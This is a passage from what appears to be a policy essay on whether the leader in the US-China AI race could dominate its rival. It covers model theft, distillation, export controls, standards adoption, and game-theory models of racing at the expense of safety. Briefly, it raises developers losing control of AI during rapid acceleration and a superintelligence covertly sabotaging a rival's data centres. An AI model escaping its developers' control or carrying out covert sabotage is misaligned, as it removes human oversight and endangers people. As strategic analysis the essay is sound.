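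The American lead therefore looks real, but far smaller than 70 points. That lead would matter a great deal if research suddenly accelerated and the follower couldn't close the gap by other means.

### How a follower could catch up

Stealing the leader's model would be the quickest way for a rival to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which a company at the top level could withstand a state's highest-priority operation. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that the companies could reach level four or five within a few months. A thief with enough chips and skilled staff could run the stolen model and start improving it at once.

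Developers could use AI to strengthen their defences, although nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Fast progress also makes anything stolen go out of date. In the worked example, a rival that obtained a three-month-old copy of the leader's model would still be 35 points behind, half the original gap, and would have to steal repeatedly to close the rest.

A rival can distill the leader's model using only its answers, without breaking into the leader's systems. Arbel and Tokson recount that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The leader can block suspicious accounts, and this seems to be working to some extent. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said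 improved safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

A leader could also keep its best model to itself and use it only for research. Rivals would then be unable to train on the model's answers, but the leader would give up revenue it needs to buy chips. And once it releases something new, rivals learn that it is possible. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, having learned from o1 which direction was worth pursuing.

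Diminishing returns could close the gap without extra effort by the follower. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down while the follower copies what the leader has already discovered. Arbel and Tokson note that performance tends to rise with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources produces the same gain. Suppose one doubling a year produces the usual gain of 14 points. Gaining 140 points in a year would then take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources.

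No company can buy a thousand times as many chips in a year. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI researchers might find more efficient algorithms, which get more out of the chips a company already has. A better algorithm could then help find the next one. The winner-take-all argument depends most on whether these gains shrink with each round, which is unknown. If they shrink quickly, the leader gets a modest burst of progress and the follower soon catches up.

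The last method is to stop the leader. A state that expected a rival to dominate it might sabotage the rival's data centres or even fire missiles at them, and some strategists want to turn that threat into a system of deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think either kind of attack could halt work at a data centre almost instantly. But the leader can improve its defences, and a government might not dare to bomb a nuclear-armed country over an AI system whose abilities it can only guess at.

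### Keeping the lead with chips

Thousands of AI systems doing research would need chips to run on, so a country that denies chips to its rival might stop the rival's research from speeding up even after the rival's models are good enough. This is the main strategic case for American export controls, and it matches the version of the worked example in which the gap never stops growing.

The imbalance in computing power is already large. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

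Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, can't easily make up the difference because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an overall advantage in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and still about 100-fold in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

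Chinese companies have got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. If each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before, the longer gaps would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. The lag would grow further if the models were weaker.

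Smugglers also evade the controls. Trade data suggest they have moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart. Scarcity also encourages developers to use chips more efficiently. Z.ai, which is still waiting to finish GLM-5.5, released a smaller model in November with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it perform as well as models around three or four times the size.

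Washington could also give away its advantage by exporting chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models and harder to steal, but it lasts only as long as American governments want to defend it.

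### How wide a gap would dominance take?

Even if the leader does pull away, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first is enough. Advocates of racing seem to assume that the first to reach some threshold, say level 30, can dominate everyone else, including a rival at level 29. It may be more plausible that level 30 can dominate level 15 but not level 29. In that case, a rival that stays fairly close is safe, even if it never leads.

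In the worked example, if dominance required a 50-point gap, a leader with a six-month head start would never achieve it at the current pace, but would do so in about four months at ten times that pace. The case for a winner-take-all race survives the objection, but it depends almost entirely on a large acceleration.

A wide gap in intelligence might also take time to become a gap in military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a rapid conversion is unlikely. Even if an AI could quickly design excellent drones and other weapons, factories would still have to build them in large numbers, and China is strong in manufacturing.

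Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. A nuclear-armed country far behind in AI could still destroy its enemy's cities, so anyone trying to conquer it would have to neutralise its nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that superintelligence could locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, which makes them hard to hack.

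The defender has the easier job because it needs only a few missiles to survive, while the attacker must stop nearly all of them on the first attempt, without a full rehearsal. A superintelligence might manage this, but its owners would have to rely on its assurance that it could, and they could lose their own cities if it was wrong.

They would also have to trust that the AI would stay under their control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to remain in control of the AI. An intelligence explosion could give one country a wide enough lead to dominate, but it would also give developers less time to check each new system before it builds the next one. That makes them more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate.

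### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had used two of them. Its economy was the world's largest and almost undamaged by the war, while the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people. If being first to a revolutionary weapon were enough for dominance, we would expect to see American dominance in those four years.

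The monopoly did bring some benefits. Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. The bomb also made American promises to protect Western Europe more believable. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, and Soviet forces didn't shoot them down, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb.

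But the monopoly didn't prevent the blockade in the first place. It also didn't stop Stalin from imposing communist governments across Eastern Europe, or lead the Soviet Union to accept an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Above all, it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

One reason is that the United States had too few bombs to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. It had only about a dozen in 1947 and around 50 a year later. The Soviet army could also have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. The other reason is that President Truman didn't want a preventive war, though some Americans called for one while the monopoly lasted.

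The American lead was also shorter than the United States expected. In mid-1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Spies had helped, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, and the first Soviet device closely copied the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

The comparison with AI is flawed in several ways, most importantly because an atomic bomb can't design a better bomb. If the monopoly had made American weapons research ten times as fast, the United States would have gained 40 years of progress in four and faced the Soviet Union of 1949 with something like the arsenal of 1985. A bomb is also useful only for destruction, so it is hard to threaten anyone with one over a minor dispute. A superintelligence might give its owner subtler tools, such as the ability to switch off a rival's power grid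 for an hour.

Other differences make dominance through AI look harder. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with during the American monopoly, while China has hundreds. In 1945 the United States was four years ahead of a rival that had no bomb. In AI it is about half a year ahead of China, whose models can do most of the same things. The United States also never tried to use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, so the outcome partly reflects American restraint, and we can't infer from it what a more ruthless government would have achieved.

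### What winning for good would require

Truman's choice is important to Arbel and Tokson's argument in Lawfare. They argue that a lead lasts only until the rival catches up, so a country that wants to win permanently has to stop the rival from ever catching up. They see three ways to do that. The leader could conquer the rival, destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it accepts permanent subordination. All three involve war, or the threat of war, against a country that hasn't attacked. They think politicians who talk about winning the race should say openly whether this is what they mean.

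A superintelligence might make conquest unnecessary by quietly disabling a rival's data centres whenever the rival came close to a breakthrough, with no army and few deaths. But a nuclear-armed state that discovered the sabotage would probably treat it as an attack, and the side in the lead would have to keep up the sabotage for decades. This may not quite be a war of conquest, but it would be close to one.

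A lead can be valuable without being decisive. Arbel and Tokson expect only minimal rewards from a temporary lead, which seems too low if research accelerates sharply. A country that was 70 points ahead for a year could fix the weaknesses in its own computer systems, develop medicines and weapons that its rival couldn't match, and negotiate from a stronger position. These benefits are large but well short of world domination, and the runner-up would get many of them later.

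A government that would never fight a war of conquest has little use for a decisive strategic advantage. Its main reason to race is to prevent someone else from getting one. If dominance requires a large lead, a government in second place can prevent it by staying close enough to the leader.

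## Does the leader get its standards adopted?

A country that can't dominate its rivals might still shape what everyone else builds. The White House claimed in its 2025 strategy, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." If that's right, the runner-up loses sales and also has to live with technical choices and rules that somebody else made.

The claim depends on what counts as an ecosystem. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but people download Chinese models more often than American ones, so both countries can claim to have the largest ecosystem. "Standards" can also mean at least three things.

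Technical specifications are the agreed formats that let products from different companies work together. A leader can spread its own by publishing a useful one first. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and within five months OpenAI and Google had said they would support it. But the owner of a popular format may gain little from it. DeepSeek accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so programmers can try DeepSeek's models in software written for OpenAI's by changing a few lines. Rivals can also block a specification in formal standards bodies. In the International Organization for Standardization, each participating country has one vote, however large its AI industry.

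People also use "standard" for the chips, software and models that others build on. These spread through sales and free downloads, and switching costs help keep customers. High prices, export controls and a buyer's fear of depending on a foreign power can stop that spread.

The third meaning covers rules and values, such as legally required safety tests or the way a chatbot describes the Tiananmen Square massacre. Developers train values into their models, so a leader's values could spread through its products. But other governments write the rules for their own markets and can legislate against those values, and users can sometimes retrain the models.

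### GSM and 5G

In the early 1980s, Europe had several incompatible mobile phone systems, so a phone from one country often didn't work in another. European telephone authorities set up a committee in 1982 to design a shared digital system, which became GSM. Operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to build it, and the first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991.

GSM, the European mobile phone standard, had a billion users around the world by 2004, although Europe had no commanding lead in the technology. A Motorola engineer made the first handheld mobile call in New York in 1973, and Japan opened the first commercial cellular network in 1979. But European operators agreed to buy the same system, which gave manufacturers a large market, while American carriers chose among several competing ones.

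Travellers could use their phones abroad, and mass production made handsets cheaper. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders, although the American company Motorola also profited because it owned many of the essential patents. The next generation of networks used a technique that Qualcomm, another American company, had championed, so Qualcomm collected royalties on phones that followed a largely European design.

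Nokia was selling about four in ten of the world's phones when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. The iPhone ran on GSM networks, so Apple benefited from the same standard that had helped Nokia grow. Apple displaced Nokia, which agreed in 2013 to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

Companies from Europe, the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea negotiated a single specification for 5G. In 2016 they argued over how networks should correct transmission errors. Qualcomm and its allies favoured one method and Huawei and its allies another, and the compromise used Qualcomm's for data and Huawei's for control signals. Huawei ended up with one of the largest collections of 5G patents. It later capped its royalty at $2.50 per phone, or half a percent of the price of a $500 handset.

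Huawei's place in the specification didn't guarantee sales of its equipment. The United States pressed its allies to keep Huawei out of their networks, and in 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. British phones still use Huawei's patented methods. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, calls the American campaign's results mixed. Huawei remains the world's largest seller of network equipment.

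Both cases count against the White House's claim. A large, coordinated market helped Europe set a standard, but the rewards went to whoever made the best products with it, and politics decided who could sell them. The pressure to agree on a standard is also weaker in AI, because chatbots, unlike phones, don't need to connect with one another.

### Which models are people adopting?

Adoption is easiest to measure for open-weight models because Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, publishes download figures. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Chinese models were also the base for 70% of the new models that people made by adapting existing ones in February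 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

Most of these downloads are of Alibaba's Qwen models. By mid-August, Hugging Face had counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion agency.

But download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests that fetch the same model repeatedly. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one to the total. Small models, which are popular for testing, make up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other organisations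 combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

Some large American models do very well in downloads. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

Traffic on OpenRouter is a better measure of use. It is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for American ones in one September week. Four weeks later, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported 86.74 trillion and 18.97 trillion. One inexpensive model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, accounted for nearly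 half of the Chinese total. The October figures also leave about 66 trillion tokens unassigned to either country, so the true shares are uncertain.

Among scientists, OpenAI's GPT has lost much of its early lead but is still twice as popular as its nearest rival. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and identified 157,446 whose authors had used a language model in their research. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's rose to 22%.

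The growth in scientists' use of Chinese models also came disproportionately from China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Download totals don't separate use in China from use abroad, so they probably exaggerate how far Chinese models have become a standard elsewhere.

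### The best model or the cheapest adequate one?

Many companies use both Chinese and American models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which its chief executive has praised as fast, capable and inexpensive, according to Brookings. For harder work, the same company might pay for an American model. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, describes research by the bank UBS on "model routing", in which software sends simple tasks to cheap models and saves the expensive ones for complex reasoning, important code and long documents. UBS found that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way.

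Routing helps explain how China can lead in usage while American companies earn far more. Suppose a company sends 90 million tokens to a cheap model at $1 per million and 10 million to a leading model at $25 per million. The cheap model processes 90% of the tokens and brings in $90, while the leading model brings in $250, or about 74% of the money. Neither supplier has much power to keep this customer, though, because routing software makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model that can do the same work.

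Customers therefore seem to be choosing the cheapest adequate model for most uses and the most capable one for the most valuable uses. The balance could shift in either direction. Routine tasks will need frontier capabilities less and less, but if the best models can run a research project or a whole department, companies may hand over work that they would never have given to a cheaper model.

### Exporting the whole stack

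A US executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. According to GPPi, at least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. A foreign "national champion", such as France's Mistral, can sometimes supply the models for its home market. No package may include a Chinese open-weight model.

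"This is a race America has to win", the Commerce official David Fogel said, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to the US AI export program, three times as many as it had expected. But GPPi cites reporting by Politico that former Commerce officials had expected far more.

In November the department chose the first 33 groups (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The "SI" in the new name stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. American diplomats will offer foreign governments a menu of the packages, and the chosen companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, covers single deals that don't include every layer.

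It's hard to tell whether the AI exports programme will change what anyone buys. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, point out that the deals most in need of government support are also the most likely to make no business sense. The profitable ones would probably happen anyway. They want Washington to concentrate on countries that could choose either the United States or China, and on uses where switching suppliers later would be costly. But those countries also most want to avoid choosing between the two.

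A buyer has good reason to worry about depending on the United States. GPPi notes that Washington recently imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. A foreign company that had built its business on those models could have lost access for reasons outside its control. If it had downloaded a Chinese model instead, it could keep running that model whatever Beijing decided, although Beijing could still block its access to the next version.

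American chip policy also makes it harder to spread American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule on overseas data centres, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. GPPi had named Brazil and Indonesia among the large markets where the export programme would probably compete with China. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore build a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one could, which won't reassure Brazilians who worry about dependence.

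Wealthy allies can get American chips more easily. In the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar to export tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The deal will put a lot of American hardware in the Gulf, but it does little for the poorer countries where Kahl and Mitre see an opening for China.

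### Selling chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that supporters believe these sales earn money for American companies and reinforce American technical standards without endangering the American lead in innovation.

Kahl worries that selling Nvidia's chips to China could divide the market. American companies would keep the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would use the extra computing power to spread cheaper models and put AI into machines and factories around the world. The United States would then have helped Nvidia's chips remain a standard at the expense of the American models that people build on.

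Refusing to sell also appears risky, because it can drive customers to rival chipmakers. Brookings reports that Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it in 2025. Export controls pushed Chinese AI developers to work more closely with Huawei and other local chipmakers. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, and has made them more compatible with Nvidia's software so that developers can switch more easily. Developers who have switched may not return to Nvidia, and they may design future models to run best on Chinese hardware.

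Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, rejects the argument that the controls backfired. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States introduced them, so he has a stake in whether they worked. He says China's leaders had already made a domestic chip industry a top priority, and that relaxing the controls would give up one of the most decisive advantages America and its allies have.

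Both accounts may be partly true. Beijing wanted its own chips long before the controls, but Chinese companies had little reason to buy inferior ones while they could still get Nvidia's. Sales of the H200 might slow their move to Huawei but couldn't prevent it if Beijing insisted, so lock-in is much less reliable when the customer's government is determined to end it. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed.

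Selling the chips would also give China computing power as soon as they were running, while the United States would gain influence only if Chinese developers stayed with Nvidia for years. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate sharply should want to withhold the chips, because a year of extra computing power could matter a great deal. The case for selling is stronger for someone who expects a long contest for customers.

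The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States both to spreading its technology and to preventing rivals from exploiting it. The two aims are compatible if the customer is Qatar and the chips stay there, but much less so if the customer is China.

### Rules from outside the lead

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers its AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of general-purpose models have to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. If the White House's theory is right, Europe should have little say over how AI works, because no European company is among the leading frontier developers.

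Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict a model's sale or remove it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Europe's power to set standards comes from its market of about 450 million relatively wealthy customers. When it costs less to make one product than two, companies often follow Europe's rules everywhere, as many did with its data protection law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models in 2025, although Meta refused.

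The effect may be weaker for AI. A developer can release a model in Europe late or leave out some features, as Apple and Meta have done. It can also limit some safeguards to European users. And the Commission would struggle to withdraw an open-weight model that was already on thousands of computers. Europe has also had trouble with its own timetable, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, partly because the technical specifications companies needed to comply weren't ready.

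China is trying to influence the rules for AI through diplomacy. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping poorer countries develop AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which has since launched under China's leadership. Chinese proposals emphasise wider access to AI and each country's right to govern it as it chooses, which appeals to governments that fear being left out.

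China doesn't need the best models to carry out these proposals, and open-weight releases make the offer of access more believable. But an organisation that stresses national sovereignty will struggle to impose rules on its members, so China may gain more goodwill than control. The White House lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies among its goals. Sullivan thinks the United States should do this by leading those bodies, and complains that the current administration seems to be stepping away from them. A country in second place can gain influence in these bodies if the leader is absent.

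### Do models carry their makers' values?

Sullivan hopes that a world running on American technology would have democratic values "baked into the code". In the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère warn that if Chinese AI becomes the foundation for everything else, Beijing will gain power over how people everywhere find and interpret information. All three assume that a model's politics come from the country that made it.

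Maarten Buyl and colleagues, mostly at Ghent University, tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, first released in 2024. They asked 17 models to describe 4,339 political figures, in English and in Chinese, without mentioning their interest in the models' opinions. They then gave each description back to the model that had written it and asked how favourable it was, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This method mostly avoids the refusals and careful neutrality that direct questions about politics often produce.

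Models consistently described people differently depending on the language, even when the same model wrote both descriptions. They described the Hong Kong democracy campaigners Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law more favorably in English, and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping more favorably in Chinese. Western and non-Western models also differed when both answered in English, including in how they described people involved in geopolitical conflicts.

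So a model's origin seems to matter, but not always because its makers intended it to. A model trained on a lot of Chinese text may absorb the views in it without anyone planning that. The Western models also disagreed among themselves about inclusion, inequality and political scandals, so the United States has no single set of American values to export. And the experiment measured what models write, which may be very different from what readers come to believe.

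CAISI, a US government body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI looked only for Chinese propaganda, so the result can't show whether American models have equivalent faults.

A company that releases a model's weights can no longer change the model's values for every user, as the owner of a closed model can, and others can retrain it. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics it believed the Chinese government censored. Most users will never retrain a model, so a Chinese model will usually keep whatever values it has, but China's most widely distributed models are also the easiest for foreigners to change.

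## How does the size of the winner's prize change the risks rivals take?

A rival deciding how much caution to give up has to compare first place with second. Economists study this choice with a simple contest between two rivals. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a rival that puts in 30 units of effort against the other's 20 wins 60% of the time. The winner receives a prize worth V, and the runner-up receives one worth S.

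Both rivals are sure of getting at least S, so they are really competing for the difference, V − S. If the other side spends *y*, a rival that spends *x* ends up on average with

S + (V − S) × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

A rival should increase its spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. For two equal rivals, that happens when each spends (V − S)/4, where V is the winner's prize and S is the prize for second place. With V at 100, each spends 25 if S is 0 and 15 if S is 40. Raising both prizes by the same amount doesn't change spending, because spending depends only on the difference between them.

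The extra effort gains the rivals nothing, since each wins half the time whether both spend 25 or both spend 15. On average, each ends up with 25 when second place is worth nothing and 55 when it is worth 40.

One side can also lower the stakes alone. Suppose only one rival makes second place worth 40 to itself. That rival then spends about 14, and the other spends about 23. The first rival's chance of winning falls to 37.5%, but its average result rises from 25 to about 48. The other rival's average result also rises, from 25 to about 39, because it faces weaker competition. The example assumes that preparing for second place is free, so any cost would be subtracted from the 48.

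A company could try harder without adding danger, for example by buying more chips while remaining just as careful. A model of the competition can therefore show how the prize affects safety only if rivals in it can get ahead by being careless.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

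A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Enmity plays the same role as the winner's advantage, W. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own, for three levels of knowledge. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

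| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case. The reason is easiest to see when all teams know each other's capability. To overtake the leader, the second team must be less careful than the leader by at least the amount it trails in capability. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team would have to drop to 0.3. It would then have a 30% chance of the full value of success, worth 0.3. Letting the leader win at enmity 0.5 would give it a 60% chance of half that value, which is also worth 0.3, so it has no reason to try to overtake.

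The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. A close race between bitter rivals is therefore the most dangerous kind, while a leader far enough ahead can be completely safe.

Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. Learning about the other teams as well can raise or lower the risk. For two teams with enmity 0.5, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a leader that can see it is well ahead doesn't need to take risks in case a rival is close.

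More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. If μ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. When μ is close to zero, no team takes any precautions.

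AI developers publish test scores and can try each other's products, so their situation is closer to the last column than the first, although they don't know what their rivals have yet to release. Nobody can measure μ for AI, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model also treats a disaster as no worse than total defeat, which is an odd assumption when the disaster could be human extinction. At enmity 1, it implies that a team that expects to lose would be no worse off if its risk-taking caused a disaster.

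### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Two states each choose to race or to pause until they can build superintelligence safely. As before, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe second place is worth 1 − W. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and C can be larger than 1. A state that races has a better chance of winning against one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a state wins after pausing, there is no risk of catastrophe.

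Take two equal rivals, and suppose that a state that races beats one that pauses 80% of the time. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 1 − W/2 on average. If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets

0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.2 × (1 − W)

The first part covers victory, with its 15% risk, and the second covers losing to a careful rival. If the rival pauses, racing beats pausing when C is less than 2.5W − 1. If W, the winner's advantage, is 1, the limit is 1.5, so a state would race unless it thought a catastrophe would be more than one and a half times as bad as victory is good. If W is 0.7, the limit falls to 0.75. If W is 0.3, pausing is better even if C is zero.

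A rival that is already racing changes the answer. Pausing then beats racing only if C is above 8.5W − 1.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Race whatever the rival does | Copy the rival | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C below 1.5 | C from 1.5 to 7.5 | C above 7.5 |
| 0.7 | C below 0.75 | C from 0.75 to 4.95 | C above 4.95 |
| 0.3 | Never | C below 1.55 | C above 1.55 |

The two limits are so far apart because a state reduces the risk of catastrophe much more by pausing when its rival also pauses. If the rival pauses, racing raises the risk from zero to 12%. When the rival races, the risk is 12% if the state pauses and 15% if it races too, so pausing lowers the risk by only three percentage points and gives up most of the state's chance of winning.

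Roussel and co-authors call the first column of outcomes Preemption. With W and C both at 1, each state gets 0.5 if both pause and 0.275 if both race. But a state that races alone gets 0.56 and leaves its rival with 0.08, so both race and do worse than if both had paused. The middle column is Trust. With C at 2, racing alone brings only 0.44, so each state prefers to pause if it believes the other will. The last column is Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing assurance that the other will.

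Their fourth outcome, Subversion, can occur only when rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both raced or both paused, W is 1 and C is 2.7. The leader does best to pause even if the laggard races. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 50% by racing while the leader pauses, and that is just worth the risk. The danger then comes from the laggard, and the leader can't remove it by pausing.

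Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also discourages racing, because speeding up is less likely to decide who wins. At the higher of the two uncertainty levels the paper plots, a state that races beats an equal rival that pauses only about 68% of the time. If W is 1, the highest C at which a state would race then falls from 1.5 to about 0.76.

Leaders act on their own estimates of W and C. Someone who thinks defeat by a rival would be as bad as extinction has a W of 1 and a C of 0, and will race. Roussel and co-authors argue that perceived C is rising, citing opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But polls are weak evidence of what a government would give up, and creating an institute requires a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development.

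*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion about the race to AGI. In its model, a catastrophe that hurts both rivals equally doesn't affect the decision to race, so making it worse deters nobody. This is right if the danger is the same whoever builds AGI and however carefully they do it. A state then faces the same risk whether it races or not, so it might as well try to win. In Roussel's example, the risks are nearly the same when the rival is racing, at 12% and 15%. But if a state's own caution makes the winning system safer, the catastrophe does affect its decision.

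The larger weakness of both models is that they leave out most of what happens during a race. In Roussel's model, states choose once, and the race stops when one succeeds. Real rivals would see each other's progress, change their minds and perhaps keep going after losing.

### How fast three companies would go

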